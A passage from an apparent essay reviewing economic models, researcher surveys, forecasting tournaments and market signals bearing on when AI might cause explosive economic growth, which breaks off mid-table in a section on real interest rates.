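Jones and Tonetti distinguish three long-run outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 5% of tasks always need people, automating the other 95% at no cost multiplies output by about 3.6 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which they assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. In the third case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth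 may or may not explode.

The outcome in that last case depends on whether automated research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect, because the easy ideas go first. Using values from the 2020 study, Jones and Tonetti assume that

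growth rate of knowledge = qR/Q³

where R is spending on research, Q is the stock of knowledge and q is a constant. Each time knowledge doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. Researchers can therefore become much more numerous, or much cheaper, without technology advancing any faster than before.

To combine this drag with the gains from automation, Jones and Tonetti calculate a single number, Φ, which has much the same role as p in Ord's equation. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth settles in the long run at

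Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. Their estimate of Φ is 0.95 if automation continues as it has in American business as a whole. With population growth of 1% a year, output per person would eventually grow by 19% a year, though the economy would take far more than a century to get near that rate.

This result is very sensitive to Φ. A Φ of 0.90 gives long-run growth of 9%, and a Φ of 0.98 gives 49%. A shortcut formula in the same paper puts Φ at about 1, the boundary for explosive growth. If the population stops growing, any Φ below 1 gives no long-run growth. If every machine improved as fast as computers have, Φ would be 2.06 and growth would explode.

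Other models depend on a different condition. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms accumulate data as they produce, and the data make their machines more productive. Increasing only data or only capital can produce only finite growth, but increasing both can send output to infinity in finite time, even when additional data become steadily less useful and labour and capital are not easy substitutes overall.

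Full automation might still fall short of explosive growth for reasons that these equations leave out. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, slow automation, difficulty making AI do what people intend, and shortages of inputs such as land and energy. They concluded that none decisively rules out a tenfold acceleration, but that nobody should be highly confident of one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu gave it even odds by the end of the century. They based this estimate on their judgement of the arguments rather than on solving a model.

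### Nordhaus's tests

In Nordhaus's model, information technology improves by 10% a year and is a fairly good substitute for people, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth rises beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the pace of innovation never changes. Capital takes over more of production, so its rapid improvement contributes more to growth.

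The model implies that certain statistics should change well before growth explodes. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published paper, lists six of these statistics.

| What should happen as explosive growth approaches | What Nordhaus found | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It is slowing down | None given |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It is rising by about half a percentage point a year | About 100 years |
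| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, its cost is falling slowly | None given |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It is slowly shrinking relative to output | None given |
| Information technology comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share is rising slowly | More than 100 years |
| Wage growth speeds up | It is slowing down | None given |

Nordhaus's dates are for when growth reaches 20% a year, below the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. In his simulation, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, so he estimated the dates by extrapolating the recent rise in that share linearly.

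Linear extrapolation is the weakest part of the method. If AI began to replace workers in large numbers, capital's share would rise faster than in previous decades, and the extrapolated date would be much earlier. The paper appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, so its data contain almost nothing about the kind of AI now in use. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

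Jones and Tonetti's results also suggest that a steady capital share of income is weak evidence against a coming growth explosion. In their central case, capital's share stays at about 36% while growth accelerates, because improving machines get cheaper as fast as they take over new tasks. The share also stays level in the version where growth explodes. The productivity slowdown is stronger evidence, since every model of acceleration implies that productivity growth must eventually rise, but it shows only that the acceleration had not started when Nordhaus collected his data.

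### From a condition to a date

To predict when growth will accelerate, a model needs a forecast of how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on history. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and to estimate what share machines performed in each period, a procedure they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The productivity of machines grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kinds of work.

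Almost all the benefit came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at tasks they already did. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) would not have happened. This estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation had been half as fast as those answers imply, the gap between machines and people could have been as small as 0.1 points a year.

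Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward in two versions. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. The American growth rate rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. For the next 75 years, the path looks the same whether machines eventually do all tasks or 3% of tasks always need people, so no one could tell from this century's growth statistics whether growth will eventually explode or stagnate.

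In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. As a rough approximation, Jones and Tonetti also put the same Φ and starting growth rate into the formula for a simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity after 23 years, in 2043. The full simulation takes almost 40 years, and they attribute the longer time to the weak links. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are better read as showing how long the acceleration, which has not yet begun, would take.

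The paper's numbers are also still changing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) discusses a version in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version in which growth in the fastest scenario is 13% in 2040, instead of just under 10%.

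Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. They disagree more about AI than about economics. Both simulations use rates of automation from a period when engineers had to design a machine or write a program for each kind of task. If one AI system can learn thousands of tasks at about the same time, those rates are a poor guide to the future pace. However, rewiring a building or caring for a patient requires capable robots as well as capable AI, and factories would have to build those robots in very large numbers.

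Jones and Tonetti's model also assumes that research uses the same mixture of goods and services as the rest of the economy, so one process automates both. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would then slow research as much as it slows consumption. In reality, research uses its own set of tasks. If AI could do all of those before it could do most other work, technology could speed up well ahead of output. Progress would then be limited by the weak links in research itself, such as slow experiments or scarce computers. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

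Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) derives the pace of automation from computing power instead of history. It combines a forecast of the computing available to AI, a rule for how much work a given amount can automate, and a growth model in which investors respond to the profits they expect. According to *On Not Feeling the AGI*, it can produce growth of 30% a year. Users choose how much computing full automation requires, so the resulting date is as uncertain as Cotra's anchors. GATE adds the economy's response to automation. If automation is profitable, investors pay for more computing, which brings the next stage forward.

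### Estimates for the next decade

Most economists' estimates of AI's near-term effect on growth are far below these scenarios. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise the growth of total factor productivity by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI can affect by the average saving on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would add less than 1% to productivity, and Aghion and Bunel's about 7%.

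Both estimates cover only the uses of AI that economists could foresee in 2024, so they cannot rule out a later growth explosion if AI becomes able to do most human work. They are evidence against the idea that widespread use of AI is enough to accelerate growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones, who expects AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly but its effect on total growth to remain modest in the medium term.

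AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade, and traced the differences to three assumptions that people can already begin to test.

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner bet $240,000 against them (Marginal Revolution, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not win the bet. MacAskill's side makes money on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20%. The 15% threshold is half that of explosive growth, but Moll would win even in Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario, in which growth is still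 below 10% in 2033.

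## Surveys of AI researchers

Economic models of automation require a forecast of when machines will be able to do most human work, and several groups have asked AI researchers for one. Their surveys focus on when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The largest series also includes a question about how likely technological progress is to speed up afterwards.

### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

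For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked when the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The typical respondent expected it to reach 50% around 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI.

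Only 170 people replied to the survey. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that 72 of them came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The AGI group also had the highest response rate. People who choose to work on AGI may well expect it sooner than other AI researchers do.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run four surveys with a broader sample, inviting researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. To count as HLMI in these surveys, machines must outperform human workers at *every* task. Respondents exclude tasks where being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and estimate when machines could do the work, not when firms would adopt them. A date in the 2040s therefore refers to a more demanding milestone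 here than in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

In each survey, AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents a second question, about the "full automation of labor". These respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks (HLMI) | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
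| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the first three surveys. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

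### How three numbers per person become one curve

Half of the participants estimate the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. The other half estimate the chance that it will be possible within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every year. It then averages everyone's probabilities year by year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

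A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points a respondent gives. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that some of the fitted curves were far from the respondents' answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match every answer exactly, however, the overall result hardly changed.

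The averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers give the chance of an event by a certain year as 1%, 2%, 10%, 90% and 97%. The mean is 40% and the median is 10%, and nobody holds a view close to the mean. Real answers about occupations are rather similar, since for 2080 and 2100 Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. Sceptics also pull down the upper end of an averaged curve, so far that the chance of automating all occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

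His preferred curve uses the median and pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and he advises reporting two points on the curve instead of a single date. Two points still don't show how much researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter a chance above 60%.

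### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

In 2023, the date researchers forecast for machines being able to do all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks. The gap was larger in 2016 and 2022, and it was still 56 years in 2024. Because occupations are made up of tasks, the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

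In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 others answered the one about occupations, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned respondents at random, which makes a difference between the groups an unlikely explanation for the gap. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but they point to several differences in how the questions were asked.

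One difference between the two groups is what they were asked just before. The occupations group first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and predict when that would happen. They therefore had a very hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. The tasks group did no such exercise and may have pictured something closer to an ordinary task.

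The assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption" also applied only to the tasks group. Respondents in the other group who feared a war or a collapse could have given later dates to allow for it, which could explain part of the gap. If there were a 20% chance that a disruption ended progress for good, the chance of HLMI would reach 50% when the original curve reached 62.5%. The original curve is at 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2073. Even this large assumed risk of permanent disruption would therefore account for only 26 of the 69 years.

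Respondents may also see an occupation as more than a set of tasks. A nurse, for example, has to decide which task comes next, notice when something is wrong and take responsibility for mistakes. Some respondents may also have considered whether patients would accept a machine, even though the question told them to ignore adoption.

The word "every" may be part of the problem, because people who give a date for "every task" may have in mind the date for nearly all of them. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and gave a 50% chance that it could do 90% in 25 years (2043) and 99% in 50 years (2068). On these answers, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%, and the last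 1% would take longer still. This fits the later date for occupations better than the date for tasks.

One result from Grace and colleagues, however, weakly supports the earlier date. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and extended that pace into the future. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for all occupations. The support is weak because HLMI depends on the slowest area, not the median one.

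Newspapers and other writers have mostly ignored the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Adamczewski found that they report the date for tasks far more often, which makes researchers as a group seem to expect full automation sooner than their answers imply.

### The chance of a tenfold speed-up

AI Impacts also asks what would happen once HLMI exists. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant answered one of three questions about this.

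In the first question, respondents give the chance that machine intelligence will dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. The median answers were 20% for two years and 80% for 30 years.

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist after the same two intervals. The median estimates were 10% and 60%.

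In the remaining question, respondents judged how likely an argument like Good's for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. The median answer was "even chance", which covers 41% to 60%.

These medians were the same in 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same medians from the 2016 survey, except that the last figure for vastly superhuman AI was 50% rather than 60%. Researchers' views on what would follow HLMI changed much less than their forecast of when it would arrive, which moved 14 years earlier over the same seven years.

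The 80% figure is weaker evidence for a *sharp* acceleration than it looks. A rate of progress that rises by 8% a year is ten times as high after 30 years, without any jump. Someone who expects that steady climb could answer 80% or more. The words "for example" also let respondents answer with a threefold or a fiftyfold increase in mind. The two-year question excludes a slow climb, and its median answer is only 20%. The question about the explosion argument lies in between, since it specifies a factor and a limit of five years. But respondents judged only whether the loop *could* have this effect, on the assumption that AI already does nearly all research.

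Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall, but thought there was a substantial chance of one. That seems right. By the median estimates, a dramatic speed-up is unlikely within two years of HLMI but has an 80% chance of happening within 30 years.

### From a date for HLMI to a date for acceleration

The surveys contain no date for the acceleration itself, but a range can be estimated by assuming that it follows HLMI by two to 30 years. If HLMI arrives in 2042, the acceleration comes between 2044 and 2072. If HLMI arrives in 2047, the range is 2049 to 2077. This range covers most of the period that other methods give for an acceleration. Starting from the date for occupations, 2116, the range is 2118 to 2146.

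None of these years should be treated as the researchers' median. HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and the lag has an 80% chance of being 30 years or less. If the two are independent, there is a 40% chance that both happen. The chance of a speed-up by 2077 is then at least 40%, because it also includes cases in which HLMI arrives after 2047 and the lag is shorter.

Adding a median lag to a median date doesn't work either. Suppose HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 2031, 2047 or 2110, which are the 20%, 50% and 80% points of the 2023 curve, and that the lag is equally likely to be 2, 8 or 30 years. The medians are 2047 and 8 years, which add up to 2055. But there are nine equally likely combinations:

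2033, 2039, 2049, 2055, **2061**, 2077, 2112, 2118, 2140

The middle value is 2061. Adding the two medians gives a date that is too early because the values in both lists extend further above the median than below it.

The answer changes again if the date and the lag are connected. For example, if AI research turns out to be easy, HLMI might come early and the next steps might also be quick. If the shortest lag always goes with the earliest date and the longest with the latest, only 2033, 2055 and 2140 remain, and the median is back at 2055. AI Impacts didn't ask anyone for the date and the lag as a pair, so we can't tell from its published medians which case is closer to the truth.

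Acceleration could also begin before HLMI if automating most AI research is enough to start it, as Cotra assumed in 2022. Such automation could come long before machines can repair roofs or perform surgery. The two-to-30-year range excludes this case because respondents counted only from HLMI onwards.

### A probability for a year, or a year for a probability

The two ways of asking produce surprisingly different forecasts. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability put the 50% point for HLMI in 2040, while those who gave a probability for each year put it in 2057. The published 2047 is a blend of the two groups' answers, as the 2042 in the next survey presumably is too.

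Adamczewski gives an example from the questions about single occupations. Respondents who were asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by fixed years gave a median probability of 50% for 2043. Among those who were asked when the probability would reach fixed levels, about 85% thought it would reach 50% by 2043.

Neither version is clearly the right one. People may hesitate to put a high probability on any particular year, and "how many years?" may invite a small round number. The median replies were suspiciously round, at 20 years for HLMI and 70 for all occupations. Two groups drawn at random from the same population differed by 17 years over an unimportant change in wording, so a difference of five or ten years between two forecasts that used different questions means very little.

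### The 13-year shift

Comparisons between AI Impacts' own surveys are safer because the organization has kept almost all the questions the same and split each sample in the same way. The date for HLMI moved by one year from 2016 to 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023.

AI Impacts had expanded its invitations from two conferences to six publication venues, but this doesn't seem to be the reason, because respondents from the new venues held similar views to those from the old. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since Grace and colleagues calculate that a difference this large among people who received fixed probabilities would arise by luck about once in 10,000 times. Even the longer of the forecasts from the two 2023 framings, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

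So opinions did change, and the obvious event between the two surveys was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is less clear what the researchers learned from it. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of those tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. But the year by which HLMI was given a 10% chance also moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027. Most of the shift in the HLMI forecast was in its later years, for which researchers have the least evidence.

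The survey data fit two possible explanations. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because ChatGPT showed a single system doing many kinds of work, which is a good reason to bring forward the date for *all* tasks without changing the date for any one of them. A year of headlines and open letters may also have made distant dates feel out of place.

By December 2024, the forecast date for HLMI had moved another five years earlier, and the wait was down to 18 years from 45 in 2016. More recent evidence is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median answer was around 2029 to 2031. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual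 tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll does not prove that the date for HLMI has moved another decade earlier, because the sample is small and AGI in this sense is much easier to achieve than HLMI, which includes physical work.

### Who answers

AI Impacts has taken more care over its sample than most. Grace explains in its *FAQ* that the invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that it pays respondents so that people without strong views will also take part. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

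Only 21% of the people invited responded in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace replies that about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. That is true, but it doesn't show that the other 90% would have given similar answers to those who responded. Her best check is on the questions about human extinction, where respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. She doesn't report the same check for the date of HLMI.

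People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction. Surveys of this kind may contain too many optimists, since people who doubt that AI will get far are less likely to make a career of it. Even a 100% response rate would not fix that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018, when attendance at a conference on human-level AI was associated with earlier forecast dates and less uncertainty.

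According to Portfolio, researchers at the companies that build the leading AI systems are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. This matters most for the questions about acceleration. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. A sample with more company staff would probably have put the chance of a rapid speed-up above 20%. Those staff see unreleased systems and know how much of their own work AI already does, but they also chose to join, and are paid by, firms whose value depends on AI advancing quickly, so the higher estimate would not necessarily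 be more accurate.

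## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and market prices

Most surveys ask each person once, without discussion. Other forecasts come from people chosen for their past accuracy, from panels whose members revise their answers or read one another's arguments, and from investors who lose money if they are wrong. These methods should encourage care, but nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast for 2060.

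### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They discussed their forecasts in four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

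Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. To count, a single publicly known system had to:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind that companies set in job interviews;
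- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

A system could pass all four tests without replacing many workers, so neither date is a forecast of faster growth. FRI asked separately whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in at least one year up to 2100. A 15% rise is half the usual threshold for explosive growth. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.75% chance and the median expert 19%.

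The two groups disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive. Superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2100 that AGI exists, and experts gave 85%. If such fast growth can happen only after AGI, dividing the probability of that growth by the probability of AGI gives the chance that AGI leads to it, about 4% for the superforecasters and 22% for the experts. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from slightly different sets of people, but it suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about what AGI would do to the economy.

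A follow-up questionnaire shows how unreliable these small probabilities are. The median superforecaster gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. Experts gave 16% and 10%. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The 2070 question used the label "transformative AI", while the 2100 question mentioned only output, and the label may have brought more vivid scenarios to mind. FRI has since found that both groups underestimated AI progress on the tournament's early questions.

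### Forecasts that people keep updating

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast, revise it and build a scored record. It has two long-running questions about AGI. The weaker version requires a system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on language and school mathematics tests, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger version requires a longer Turing test, harder tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a model car.

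Hadshar reports that the median on 31 October 2022 was 2028 for the weaker version and 2040 for the stronger one. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032, so the stronger date had moved about eight years earlier while the weaker one had barely moved. The crowd's forecasts can also change quickly. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that the Metaculus date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier within a few months.

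Forecasters with good track records also disagree. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would declare by then that AGI existed. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass a Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts, and it made its forecast after ChatGPT came out. These differences in definition and timing probably don't fully explain the gap.

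The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

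The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same condition. The 14-year gap between the two groups in 2022 has disappeared, although the definitions and many of the participants differ from those in 2022.

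Because the 2050 median is conditional, the experts' overall probability of AGI is only about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If it rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

There is no objective test for AGI, so FRI uses panelists' future agreement to settle the question. This allows forecasts to be scored, but the results can be misread. For an earlier question, forecasters estimated what share of panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as rapid, and FRI reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" and 70% something else should answer 30%, even though the chance that "rapid" wins is zero. FRI corrected its wording after a reader pointed out the mistake.

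FRI asks many of its panelists the same question more than once, so it can show that individuals have changed their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

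In 2026 the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35%. Both examples mark the start of a growth mode in Hanson's account, so the experts seem to consider a change on that scale quite possible within 14 years, although their forecasts of economic growth are far more modest.

### Economists' forecasts of growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Every group's median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 1.7% in official and private long-run forecasts.

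Participants also made forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and as cheap and reliable as people are today. Robots can work in any home or factory, and autonomous researchers do in months or days what used to take years. That would be a sharp acceleration in science well before the 2040s. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

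The median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5% in 2050, even assuming rapid progress. The 80% interval ran from 1% to 7%, and 7% is less than a quarter of the threshold for explosive growth. Growth of 3.5% rather than 2.5% would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, a big difference in income but not a new growth mode.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and some industries will still need people. Ageing, trade wars and political instability could offset part of the gain. Several economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

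Slow adoption is a much stronger reason to expect low growth in 2030 than in 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to use the new systems. A low growth forecast for 2050 therefore has to rest mainly on lasting bottlenecks, such as the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, or on governments and voters holding automation back. The lack of a precedent for double-digit growth is also weaker evidence here than usual, because no developed economy has had machines that could do most human work.

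Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of the effects of AI progress rather than of the progress itself. Two economists can therefore agree on when AI will surpass people at most tasks and still give very different dates for an acceleration, or one may give no date.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about growth again between 16 June and 7 July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. These figures are higher than the economists', but they come from a different group and cover more countries, so they don't show that economists have changed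 their minds. For emerging and developing economies, the median forecast is still close to 6%, partly because some panelists expect robots to bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

### METR's pilot study

Forecasters might settle much of the disagreement about growth earlier if they could agree on whether AI will speed up AI research. METR (2025) ran a pilot study on this question with FRI. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

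The threshold was a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice as much computing power, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for example, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

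The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the part most likely to accelerate, and that a similar jump in physical computing power was unlikely.

When participants then assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. The superforecasters' doubts were therefore largely about whether AI would reach that level in time. Oddly, the assumption barely changed the experts' median. There were eight participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so a median can hide wide disagreement. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

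The two groups still disagreed widely about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean AGI, while superforecasters pointed to physical limits and expected people to intervene. As in the 2022 tournament, the groups disagreed mostly about how much advanced AI would change the world outside the laboratory.

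### What interest rates should show

Market prices can also show what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 30 years have less reason to save for that time. If investors expected either outcome, they would want fewer long-term bonds, and bond prices would fall until the bonds offered a higher return.

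A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a bond pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and that people otherwise value the future as much as the present. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will consume 1.81 times as much when the bond pays out. They would pay $100/1.81, or about $55, for it today, a return of 2% a year after inflation.

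If growth were instead 2% for 20 years and then 30% for ten, consumption would be about 20 times as high as today, so the bond would be worth only $5 now. The bond would be worth nothing if humanity went extinct before it paid out. With an even chance of normal or explosive growth, people would pay $30, the average of $55 and $5, for an annual return of 4.1%.

| Chance of the event | Bond price and real rate if the event is explosive growth | Bond price and real rate if the event is extinction |
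|---|---|---|
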